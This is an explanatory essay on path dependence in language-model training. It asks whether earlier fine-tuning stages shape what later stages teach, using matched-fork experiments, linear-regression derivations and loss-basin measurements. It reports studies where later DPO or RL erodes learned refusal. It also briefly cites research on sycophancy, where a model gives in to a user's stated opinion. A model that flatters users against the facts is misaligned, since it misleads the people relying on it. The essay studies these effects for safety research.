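# Can one fine-tuning stage shape how a model generalizes from every later stage?

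## Training in stages, and how one stage could affect the next

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. Each stage is a continuous period of training on one kind of data with one objective. It starts from a checkpoint, which is the model's weights saved at one moment of training, usually the end of the previous stage. The handoff is the point where one stage ends and the next begins. Developers mostly judge a stage by the model's scores at the handoff, and they tend to treat two checkpoints with the same scores as interchangeable.

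Training is path dependent if the outcome of a stage depends on what the model learned earlier, even among models that had similar scores when the stage began. The strongest version of this idea is that one fine-tuning stage can shape how a model generalizes from every later stage. This might happen because the stage moves the weights into a basin, a region of low loss that later updates do not leave. The question matters for safety because developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests in one stage, and then they or others train it further on something different.

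### How developers build a current model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The network starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes the process in unusual detail. The largest of the six has about 375 billion weights and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing at this stage.

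Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The same model was trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents and more reasoning and code. The term is recent. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it lacks a standard definition. Midtraining is mainly continued training on ordinary documents, after most of pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. The boundary between midtraining and later stages isn't strict, though. The K2 developers already included transcripts of agents at work in their midtraining data, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe adding instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for the next stage.

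Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it to imitate example responses to prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers commonly compute the loss only on the response tokens, as with the small OLMo 2 model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). Preference optimization, usually direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

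Ettinger and colleagues ran the stages in roughly that order: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle, then SFT, DPO and RL. Other laboratories sometimes build a stage on several models from the previous one. The K2 team trained five separate copies of its largest midtrained model with RL, one for each domain such as search or tool use, merged their weights into one model, and did SFT last. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialists with fine-tuning and RL, then training a single model to match the outputs of more than ten of them.

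Nor does the sequence end at release. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them, on data that the original developer never sees.

### What an update does

The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on some data; in next-token prediction it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that in fact came next. The gradient records, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. In its simplest form, one update moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

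θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is all the model's weights, L is the loss on the current stage's data, ∇L is the gradient of that loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A stage consists of many such updates.

We'll call the earlier stage A and the later one B. In the formula, B's data determine the function L, but the gradient also depends on the current weights, and B starts from the weights A produced. This starting point could have a lasting effect because a great many settings of a large network's weights have nearly the same low loss on B, and they can behave differently on other inputs. If L were shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point, small steps from any start would end up at the bottom, so the starting point would not matter for long.

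In DPO and RL, A has further influence. The DPO loss for one pair of responses is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to response y, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from a fixed reference model π₀. That reference is normally the checkpoint at the handoff. The product of A is therefore part of B's objective. In RL the model generates its own training examples, so whatever A made likely is what B gets to score.

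Updating all of a released model's weights takes a lot of memory and compute, so people who fine-tune one often train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V, so the layer computes with W + UV. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, U and V together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. But the model can still behave quite differently with the adapter in place, so leaving W unchanged does not by itself protect what the model learned in stage A.

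### Retention, trainability and generalization

A could change three things about B. Retention is how much of A survives B. Trainability is how fast the model learns B. Generalization is what the model does, after B, on inputs that B did not cover. The bold claim about fine-tuning is about generalization, but much of the evidence is about retention. A model might retain everything it learned in A and still generalize from B as it would have without A.

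In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, trained them on a music corpus until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part of the music corpus. This early exposure made almost no difference to music loss just before the chemistry stage, but models with more of it retained more of their music performance afterward. Those models had also seen more music in total, which might explain the result, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a fixed number of music tokens. Early exposure still improved retention, but the models that had it were no longer level with the others before the chemistry stage and started it with worse music loss.

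In practice, developers worry about trainability. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a one-billion-weight model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, later checkpoints did no better than earlier ones before fine-tuning, but they did better after the same fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of how a new team pretrained a 30-billion-weight model, reports that checkpoints ranked differently before and after fine-tuning, so the team began judging them by small trial runs of SFT. Ettinger and colleagues likewise tested candidate midtraining mixes for "post-trainability". Even the learning-rate schedule may matter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models pretrained without learning-rate decay do better after SFT.

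*K2-Horizon* reports two more cases. For the models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, RL on coding worked better from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics than from the midtrained one. For the smallest model, RL on mathematics straight after midtraining made the outputs lose their variety, so the team switched to alternating mathematics with coding. These are engineers' observations without controls, but they suggest that the starting checkpoint matters.

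Generalization is harder to measure. Suppose B is a few thousand examples in which the model declines to help somebody break into a computer network. Two models may fit those examples equally well, while only one also declines to help pick a lock. To see the difference, we have to score the inputs B covered separately from those it did not. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with opinion surveys in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They trained models on answers typical of particular demographic groups, then tested them on reworded training questions and on questions absent from training. The learned leaning carried over to the new questions, but more weakly.

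### The matched fork

A single training run cannot show path dependence. As Liu and colleagues point out, each stage starts from the checkpoint of the one before, so the effect of the current stage and the effects inherited from earlier ones arrive together. Separating them takes a fork:

1. Copy one checkpoint.
2. Give each copy a different version of stage A, of the same length.
3. Check that the copies score alike at the handoff.
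4. Give every copy the same stage B, with the same data and settings.
5. Compare what the copies do afterwards.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, did this on a model with one billion weights. They made six copies of it after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each on another 500 million tokens from one of six sources: two kinds of web text, writing about norms and model behaviour, safety text, mathematics, and synthetic educational text. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal. After SFT, the web copy and the safety copy were within about a point of each other on refusal, general capability and instruction following. The same DPO, on preference data that did not target safety, then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy, averaged over three random seeds.

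A copy that refuses more after B may simply have refused more before it. Lu and colleagues therefore compare refusal erosion, the refusal rate before B minus the rate after. Their safety copy also began with a refusal rate no higher than the web copy's, so a higher starting rate can't explain why it would refuse more after B. Near 100%, there is little room for differences to show, and Lu and colleagues set the measure aside for one test where their models were close to that ceiling. A refusal rate also counts only whether a model refuses, not how close it is to complying. If the test takes the most likely output, a model that refuses with probability 0.95 and one that refuses with probability 0.55 both count as refusing, but the same shift toward compliance will make the second stop refusing first. A difference in erosion that arose this way would still count as path dependence, but it would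 have a fairly simple explanation.

The copies' weights may also move different distances during B. A copy that barely changes will keep more of everything, including refusal. Lu and colleagues checked this in two ways. In the one pair of runs they measured, DPO changed the weights of both copies by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer. And when B was RL on finding greatest common divisors, the copies learned the task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct), but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. When the later stages differ, the experiment has to be designed to match the distance. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of LoRA adapters under further training, matches the learning rate times the number of updates, so 60 updates at 0.0001 count the same as 20 at 0.0003. This equalizes the nominal step, but only approximately equalizes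 how far the weights move.

It is unclear whether Lu and colleagues' result shows retention or generalization. Refusal came from SFT, and some of it survived DPO. But DPO never trained on refusal directly, so the drop in refusal also reflects how each copy generalized from DPO to requests it did not cover.

### The view that later training decides

A simpler account is that B's data and learning rate determine the outcome, and B overwrites A. This fits everyday experience, since fine-tuning generally does what people want, and good evidence supports it. Liu and colleagues ran a second round of SFT on eleven checkpoints whose agreement with Democratic survey answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. When between 40% and 60% of the new examples came from one side, the model ended up evenly balanced regardless of its starting point.

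*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence by tracking, question by question, where a model gives in to a user's opinion. In most of the model families it covers, this pattern at one pretraining checkpoint barely predicts the pattern at the next (correlations of 0.01 to 0.13, after adjusting for how the model answers without pressure). Between neighbouring checkpoints after pretraining, in the Olmo and Tülu 3 families, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.99. The pattern therefore settles late, but since nobody forked these models, the results do not rule out that the same SFT would have produced a different pattern after different pretraining.

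In Liu and colleagues' results, overwriting seems a fair description of what SFT does to the answers it directly trains, but it is a poor description of what DPO and RL do, at least in this setting. DPO on balanced data left their checkpoints close to where they had started, and for some starting points no mixture of data restored the balance once the later stages included RL. Models with the same final score also differed in how easily an instruction could change their answers. Among models that ended up neutral after two stages, an instruction to pick the opposing answer flipped 58% of the relevant answers if the first stage had also been neutral, and 7% or less if the first stage had leaned to one party.

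All of this concerns the next stage. A claim about "every later stage" is much stronger, because it covers all data, methods, learning rates and lengths of training. Taken literally, it is false, because a high enough learning rate will destroy anything a model has learned. There are less extreme counterexamples too. When Lu and colleagues followed the safety text with 500 million tokens of web text, before SFT, the protection mostly disappeared. It also shrank when they forked the model later in pretraining, from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 at 4 trillion.

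A defensible version of the claim would have to specify a range of later fine-tuning, such as the kinds and amounts people ordinarily do after release. Testing it would take several stages in a row, because even a sizeable effect on the next stage could fade quickly. If each new stage removed a quarter of the effect, less than a third would remain after four stages. Lu and colleagues ran only one stage after their matched handoff, as did Feng and colleagues.

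## Why later training data can leave earlier training in place

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which the effects of an earlier training stage can survive a later one, and we can calculate exactly what survives. The model multiplies each number in an input x by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w·x. The later stage, B, has examples whose inputs are the rows of a matrix X and whose targets are listed in y. Weights w fit B perfectly if Xw = y. When there are more weights than examples, and the examples don't contradict each other, infinitely many choices of w satisfy this equation, and the one that training reaches depends on the weights it starts from, which the earlier stage set.

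### The projection formula

The gradient of the squared error ½‖Xw − y‖² is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of B's inputs. Each update therefore moves the weights along those inputs and nowhere else. A direction at right angles to every input in B never changes, however long training lasts. If gradient descent starts from w_A, the weights that stage A produced, and runs with a small enough learning rate until the error reaches zero, it ends at

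w_B = (I − X⁺X) w_A + X⁺y

X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when no input in B is a combination of the others. X⁺y gives the smallest-norm weights that fit B, the same weights that training from zero would reach. X⁺X is a projection that keeps only the part of any weights that lies along B's inputs. I is the identity matrix, so I − X⁺X keeps the rest. B's data therefore determine the part of the final weights that lies along B's inputs, and stage A determines the rest.

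Training on B can only add a combination of B's inputs to w_A, so w_B = w_A + Xᵀc for some list of numbers c. Requiring Xw_B = y gives c = (XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw_A), and so w_B = w_A + X⁺(y − Xw_A), which is the formula rearranged. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) use this version in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* and point out that, of all the weights that fit B perfectly, w_B is the closest to w_A. A developer could exploit this. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) outlines an algorithm that controls which solution gradient descent reaches.

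### An example with two weights

Suppose B has a single example, with input (1,1) and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it. If the weights start at (0,0), the output is 2 too low, and gradient descent raises both equally until they reach (1,1). If they start at (2,0), the output is already 2, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay at (2,0). Both models fit B perfectly, but they differ on the new input (1,−1), where the output is the first weight minus the second. The model that started at (0,0) outputs 0, and the one that started at (2,0) outputs 2.

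The formula gives the same result. I − X⁺X maps the starting weights (2,0) to (1,−1), their component at right angles to (1,1). Adding X⁺y, which is (1,1), gives (2,0) again.

Every point on the straight line between (1,1) and (2,0) also fits B perfectly, so the two models are in the same basin. The effects of earlier training can therefore persist even when no region of high loss separates the two models.

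A matched fork requires starting points that score alike on B at the handoff, and these two did not. The starting points (0,0) and (1,−1) do, because both output 0 on B's input. Training moves each of them by (1,1), to (1,1) and (2,0), so their outputs on the input (1,−1) differ by as much as before. On the input (1,0), B adds 1 to both outputs, raising them from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2.

This holds for every linear model, because the change X⁺(y − Xw_A) depends on stage A only through the model's outputs on B's inputs. If two copies give the same outputs on those inputs when stage B begins, B changes their answers to every other question by the same amount. A linear model can therefore keep what it learned in stage A, but A can't alter what such copies learn from B. Lu and colleagues' web and safety copies lost different amounts of refusal in the same DPO stage. The copies may have already differed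 on the preference data, or equal shifts in their outputs may have produced unequal changes in the refusal rate. If neither explanation is right, the difference came from something nonlinear.

If B gains one more example, with input (1,−1) and target 0, only the weights (1,1) fit both examples, and training ends there from any start. X⁺X is now the identity matrix, so I − X⁺X is zero and nothing from A remains. A hundred more copies of the first example would have changed nothing, because they would not have covered the direction it left open. The range of directions that B covers matters more here than the number of examples. This may help explain how a 2% share of conflicting examples could reverse a model's behaviour in a language-model experiment described later.

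### Weight decay and early stopping

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in weight space that training leaves unchanged a "frozen subspace". Their networks started from random weights, so what remained in that subspace was noise, and they recommended starting with small weights. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so what remains there is what the model learned in earlier stages.

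Weight decay slowly removes the part of the weights that B's inputs don't use. Each update multiplies every weight by 1 − ηρ, slightly less than one, where η is the learning rate and ρ is the strength of the decay. The gradient rebuilds the weights along B's inputs, but not the rest. In the one-example version of B, the model at (2,0) drifts toward (1,1), and its answer on (1,−1) falls from 2 toward 0. With η = 0.00001 and ρ = 0.1, ordinary settings for fine-tuning, 10,000 updates remove only about 1% of the unused part, and removing half takes nearly 700,000. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to erase much in a short fine-tuning stage. Other methods work faster. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that shrinks the weights in these directions, after which test error no longer depends on the size of the starting weights.

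With a LoRA adapter, weight decay has the opposite effect. It shrinks the adapter toward zero, which returns the model to the earlier checkpoint.

Early stopping preserves more of the earlier training, including some that B's data would eventually overwrite. Advani and Saxe show that the distance left to travel in each direction shrinks as e^(−λt/τ), where t is training time, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and λ measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. Suppose B's second example is the weaker input (0.1, −0.1), still with target 0. Then λ is 2 along (1,1) and 0.02 along (1,−1). By the time training has covered 95% of the distance in the first direction, it has covered 3% in the second. A model that started at (2,0) still outputs 1.94 on the input (1,−1), and it would have to train a hundred times as long to bring that down to 0.1. Its error on the weak example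 is only about 0.2, so the loss barely reflects how much remains to be learned.

Stopping training early has much the same effect as penalizing distance from the starting weights. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) proves an equivalence of this kind for a sequence of linear tasks. In practice, people typically stop early, after two to five passes through the data, because longer training brings diminishing returns and may overfit, according to *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026).

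Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, applied such a penalty directly when fine-tuning LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, to classify the sentiment of sentences. A moderate penalty reduced the distance the weights moved, from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. Most of the movement was evidently unnecessary, since weights much closer to the start worked almost as well. Only the strongest penalty, five times larger, clearly reduced accuracy, to 89.3%.

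### Forgetting over a sequence of linear tasks

The formula also covers longer sequences, as long as each stage starts from the weights that the last one left and trains until it fits. Evron and colleagues' 2022 paper asks how badly such a model does on its earlier tasks by the end. It assumes that some single set of weights, w*, fits every task. Subtracting w* from both sides of the formula gives

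w_B − w* = (I − X⁺X)(w_A − w*)

A projection never lengthens a vector, so no stage moves the weights further from w*. But the model can still get worse at an earlier task. Suppose task A has input (1,0) and target 1, and task B has input (1,1) and target 2. Training on A from zero gives weights (1,0), and training on B then moves them to (1.5, 0.5). The model now outputs 1.5 on A's input, even though weights of (1,1) would have fitted both tasks. If A's input had been (1,−1), which is at right angles to B's, training on B would not have changed the model's output on A.

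Evron and colleagues prove the general version for two tasks. B is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever the targets, only if every principal angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. (Principal angles extend the ordinary angle between two lines to larger subspaces.) Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting. Evron and colleagues also construct long sequences, with each task seen once, in which the average error on earlier tasks approaches the maximum possible. Each task differs only slightly from its neighbour, so each stage brings the weights little closer to w*, but the last task is very different from most of the early ones. Together, the stages can therefore cause forgetting that no single one of them would.

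Forgetting fades if the tasks repeat. In the example with (1,0) and (1,1), alternating between A and B halves the error on A each time. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that forgetting also fades if the tasks come in random order, even if none ever repeats. Their bound for any number of weights falls as 1/k^(1/4) after k stages, so halving it takes sixteen times as many stages. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, credit Dereziński and Dong with improving the rate to 1/k earlier in 2026, and extend that result to larger learning rates. The rate can't improve further in the worst case, because a lower bound of the same order applies to every continual learning method, as *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025)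 notes.

These guarantees offer little reassurance about language models. Developers usually run training stages in a fixed order without repeating earlier ones, and the theory allows near-total forgetting in that case. The assumption that one set of weights can fit the data from every stage also fails when a later stage contradicts an earlier one, for example when someone fine-tunes a model to comply with requests it had learned to refuse.

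### When a large network behaves like the example

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. But if the weights move only a short way from the checkpoint at the handoff, θ_A, the output changes almost linearly with them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_A) + ∇f(x; θ_A) · (θ − θ_A)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output on x, not of the loss. As long as the approximation holds, the projection formula still applies, with these gradients in place of the inputs. Researchers call this regime lazy training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that a network linearized this way also ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. The dot product of two examples' gradients measures how much a small update on one example changes the output on the other. The table of all these products is the neural tangent kernel.

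In linear regression the inputs are the same whatever stage A did, but a network's kernel depends on θ_A through its gradients. Stage A can therefore influence which other inputs an update on B affects, and two checkpoints with the same outputs on B's data could generalize from B differently even if training on B is perfectly lazy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, show a related effect on trainability. They pretrained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained them further with RL. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the kernel suited the rare digits and the longer RL took to learn them.

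The approximation is exact when training updates only a final linear layer. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) uses it to predict, before B begins, how B will change the model's outputs on A. The prediction is only locally valid when training updates all the weights.

How well the approximation works in full fine-tuning depends on the task. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently met a lenient standard for lazy training, which required the linearized model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The other tasks tended to have awkward prompts, such as a bare colon for classifying questions. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a natural prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model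 is already nearly right and needs to change very little.

Newer measurements on larger models also support the linear approximation for modest updates. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports approximation errors below 0.02 for four models with 7 to 34 billion weights on two simple tasks, with the smallest errors in the two largest models. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026), a single update to one layer of a four-billion-weight model changed its outputs about as much as the linear approximation predicted, until the step became very large. The kernel changes during fine-tuning, but according to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), its directions stay very stable, so training mostly amplifies features the model already had.

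Linear approximations were much less accurate for models trained with long SFT. Nguyen and colleagues compared released models with their linear approximations using KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict identical probabilities. Four models trained with RL scored between 0.04 and 0.13, while two trained with SFT scored 12.7 and 17.9. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that SFT overwrote earlier survey answers more readily than DPO or RL did. But both SFT runs turned a base model into a reasoning model, a much larger change than a few dozen examples would make, so the gap may be due as much to the amount of training as to the method.

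RL also leaves the lazy regime if it runs long enough. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model only on hard math problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the approximation began to fail and the model gradually lost accuracy on easy problems. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews theories in which networks start in a linear phase and later change their features, and it gives weight decay a central role in that change.

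The optimizer matters too. Most developers use Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately. Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam's steps early in training by keeping only the sign of each number in the gradient, and such steps no longer lie along B's inputs. If B has one example, with input (2,1) and target 3, gradient descent starting from zero ends at weights of (1.2, 0.6). Sign updates end at (1,1), which includes some movement along (1,−2), at right angles to the input. Adam can therefore alter effects of earlier training that plain gradient descent would leave in place, even in a linear model.

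Outside the lazy regime, the formula no longer gives the end point of training, but many different weights may still fit B's data. Unlike in linear regression, these weights can form a curved set or several separate regions with high loss between them.

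## Loss basins, and whether they predict how a model generalizes

A linear model trained with squared error has only one basin. Its loss is convex, so mixing two sets of weights that fit the data always gives another set that fits. This isn't guaranteed for a network with hidden layers. Researchers usually say that two trained networks are in different basins when both have low loss but the weights halfway between them have high loss.

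### How to measure a barrier

Take two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and mix them in various proportions. The barrier between them is

sup_α [ L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1−α)L(θ₂) ]

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of θ₁ in the mixture, and sup_α means the largest value over all mixtures. The last two terms average the two models' own losses in the same proportions, so the barrier is the most by which any mixture does worse than that average.

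Suppose θ₁ has a loss of 0.30 and θ₂ a loss of 0.20, and mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% of θ₁ have losses of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.60. The corresponding weighted averages of the two models' losses are 0.225, 0.25 and 0.275, so the mixtures exceed them by 0.275, 0.65 and 0.325. The largest excess, 0.65, is the barrier estimated from these three mixtures. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used 11 evenly spaced values of α, including the two endpoints. Two models with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) traces the term to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019).

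A tiny network shows how a barrier can arise. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, so each input is multiplied by two weights. Stage A has one example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. Model P has u₁ = v₁ = 1 and its other weights at 0, so it uses only the first input. Model Q has u₂ = v₂ = 1 and its other weights at 0, so it uses only the second. Both fit the example perfectly. Halfway between them, all four weights are 0.5, the output is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the loss (half the squared error) is 0.125, which is the barrier. P and Q also generalize differently, since on the input (1,0) P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0.

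A curve between the same two models avoids the barrier. On this curve, u₁ = v₁ = cos t and u₂ = v₂ = sin t, with t running from 0 to 90 degrees. Since cos²t + sin²t = 1, every model on the curve fits the example perfectly, even though reliance shifts entirely from the first input to the second.

Earlier studies of large networks had found curved low-loss paths between any pair of solutions. Counting those paths would put every good model in a single basin, so *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) considered only straight lines. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) has since found curved paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images to text. Curved paths are so common that finding one tells us very little about the two models it connects. From here on, two models share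 a basin if there is no barrier on the straight line between them.

A barrier on the straight line between two networks can also appear when they compute the same function. If both halves of the tiny network read the same input, P and Q would compute the same function, because Q is P with its hidden units in a different order, but the barrier would still be 0.125. To account for this permutation symmetry, researchers sometimes reorder one network's units to match the other's before they measure the barrier. Reordering matters most when the networks started from different random weights. When Kwok and colleagues tried it on networks that began as copies of one parent, the barriers did not shrink. LoRA adapters have a similar symmetry, since quite different factors U and V can have the same product, so it is safer to mix the products than the factors.

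### When copies of one checkpoint separate

Frankle and colleagues tested when in training chance stops affecting which basin a network ends up in. They partly trained an image classifier, copied it, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. They called the network stable if error rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. When copied at the very start of training, only the smallest network was stable. For the others, networks partway along the line did no better than guessing. These networks became stable when copied later. This took 3% of training for one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and 1.5% for another. On ImageNet, which is much larger, it took 20% and 16%.

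A copy made later in training has fewer steps left in which to diverge, and that alone could have produced the trend. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 copy for the full number of steps, whatever its starting point, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The results showed no visible difference. This control is relevant here because a new fine-tuning stage also restarts the learning rate. But the data and the objective stayed the same, so it didn't test a change from one training stage to another.

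Neyshabur and colleagues studied training in two stages, taking a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuning it on other kinds of images, including clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. Two fine-tuning runs from the pretrained weights generally had no loss barrier between them, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either run. Two runs from random weights had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights. The runs from pretrained weights also made similar mistakes, and their final weights were closer together, at a distance of 178 on clip art compared with 822 for runs from random weights.

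This is good evidence that one stage can determine which basin the next stage ends in. But the comparison is between pretraining and no pretraining, which differ far more than two versions of midtraining do. It does not show whether two different pretraining runs would have led to different basins, or whether that difference would have changed the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints. ImageNet accuracy jumped twice during pretraining, each time when the learning rate dropped, but fine-tuning from the checkpoint just before a jump worked about as well as fine-tuning from the one just after. A checkpoint's ImageNet accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well it would fine-tune. They suggest that the network enters its final basin at some point during pretraining, and that pretraining beyond that point does little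 to improve the fine-tuned model.

In forks like these, the copies see different data for the rest of the run, so it is hard to tell how small a difference would have separated them. To remove this randomness, Kwok and colleagues trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, changed the weights of one copy slightly, and then trained both on identical examples in identical order. Without the change, the two copies finish exactly alike. In a small image network at the start of training, changing a single weight by less than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware was enough to leave a barrier between the copies at the end. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, it took a change about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

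Pretrained image networks were even more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10. If the copies started from a late enough checkpoint, the barriers between them were 0.00 for changes of up to 1%. But the finished copies were about 40 units apart, so they had moved to quite different places within one basin.

Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned three checkpoints of MultiBERT, a re-creation of the early language model BERT, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced both the largest barriers and the most accurate models. On one of those tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy after fine-tuning was 91% for the last checkpoint and 84% for the earliest. OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a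 billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining when the next stage was grade-school mathematics. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model can overfit its pretraining data and become brittle.

In one reported case, two released image models of the same size had the same initial pretraining, but one had also been fine-tuned on a smaller version of ImageNet. After both were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the barriers were about ten times as large for the model with the extra stage. This is a single pair of models, and the details of the extra stage are unknown, but the result conflicts with the simple picture in which each stage settles the weights more firmly into one basin.

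In language models, the distance between two copies is also a poor proxy for the barrier between them. In small image networks, copies that finished farther apart had predictably larger barriers, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation in the fine-tuned language models. We therefore can't infer from the equal weight changes in Lu and colleagues' web and safety copies whether the two were in the same basin.

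### Basins that match different rules

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence that basins predict generalization. It studies BERT models fine-tuned on three tasks: 100 models on MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), 100 on QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) and 48 on CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). Every run started from the same pretrained checkpoint. The MNLI and QQP runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer. The CoLA runs differed only in data order.

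The MNLI models were tested on unfamiliar inputs from HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For example, a model that only checks for shared words will predict that "The judge thanked the lawyer" implies "The lawyer thanked the judge". QQP has a similar test with rearranged questions, and the CoLA models were tested on sentences from a different set of linguistics papers.

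Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by a stricter version of the barrier that they call the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. If the losses along a line are 0.40, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40, no mixture has a higher loss than the ends, so the barrier is zero. But the middle point is 0.10 above its neighbors, so the convexity gap is 0.10. They measured this gap on ordinary examples of the task and used no HANS data to group the models.

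The MNLI runs fell into a group of 88 and a group of 12. The two groups scored almost the same on ordinary MNLI questions, at 84.4% and 83.9%. On HANS pairs that share all their words but should be answered no, the larger group got 30.1% right and the smaller group 9.6%, both worse than a coin flip. But the smaller group tended to do better on HANS pairs that test for a different shortcut, one based on grammatical structure. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger group's basin had learned something about syntax, with its own characteristic errors, while those in the other basin treated a sentence as an unordered set of words.

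Basin membership still leaves most of the variation in HANS scores unexplained. Scores in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points. Given that spread and the group means and sizes, membership accounts for roughly 30% of the variance across the 100 runs. A model's exact position relative to the two groups predicted its score better than membership did. Models in the smaller basin also had room to improve, since mixtures of two of them had clearly lower loss on the shared-word pairs than either model alone, though not always higher accuracy.

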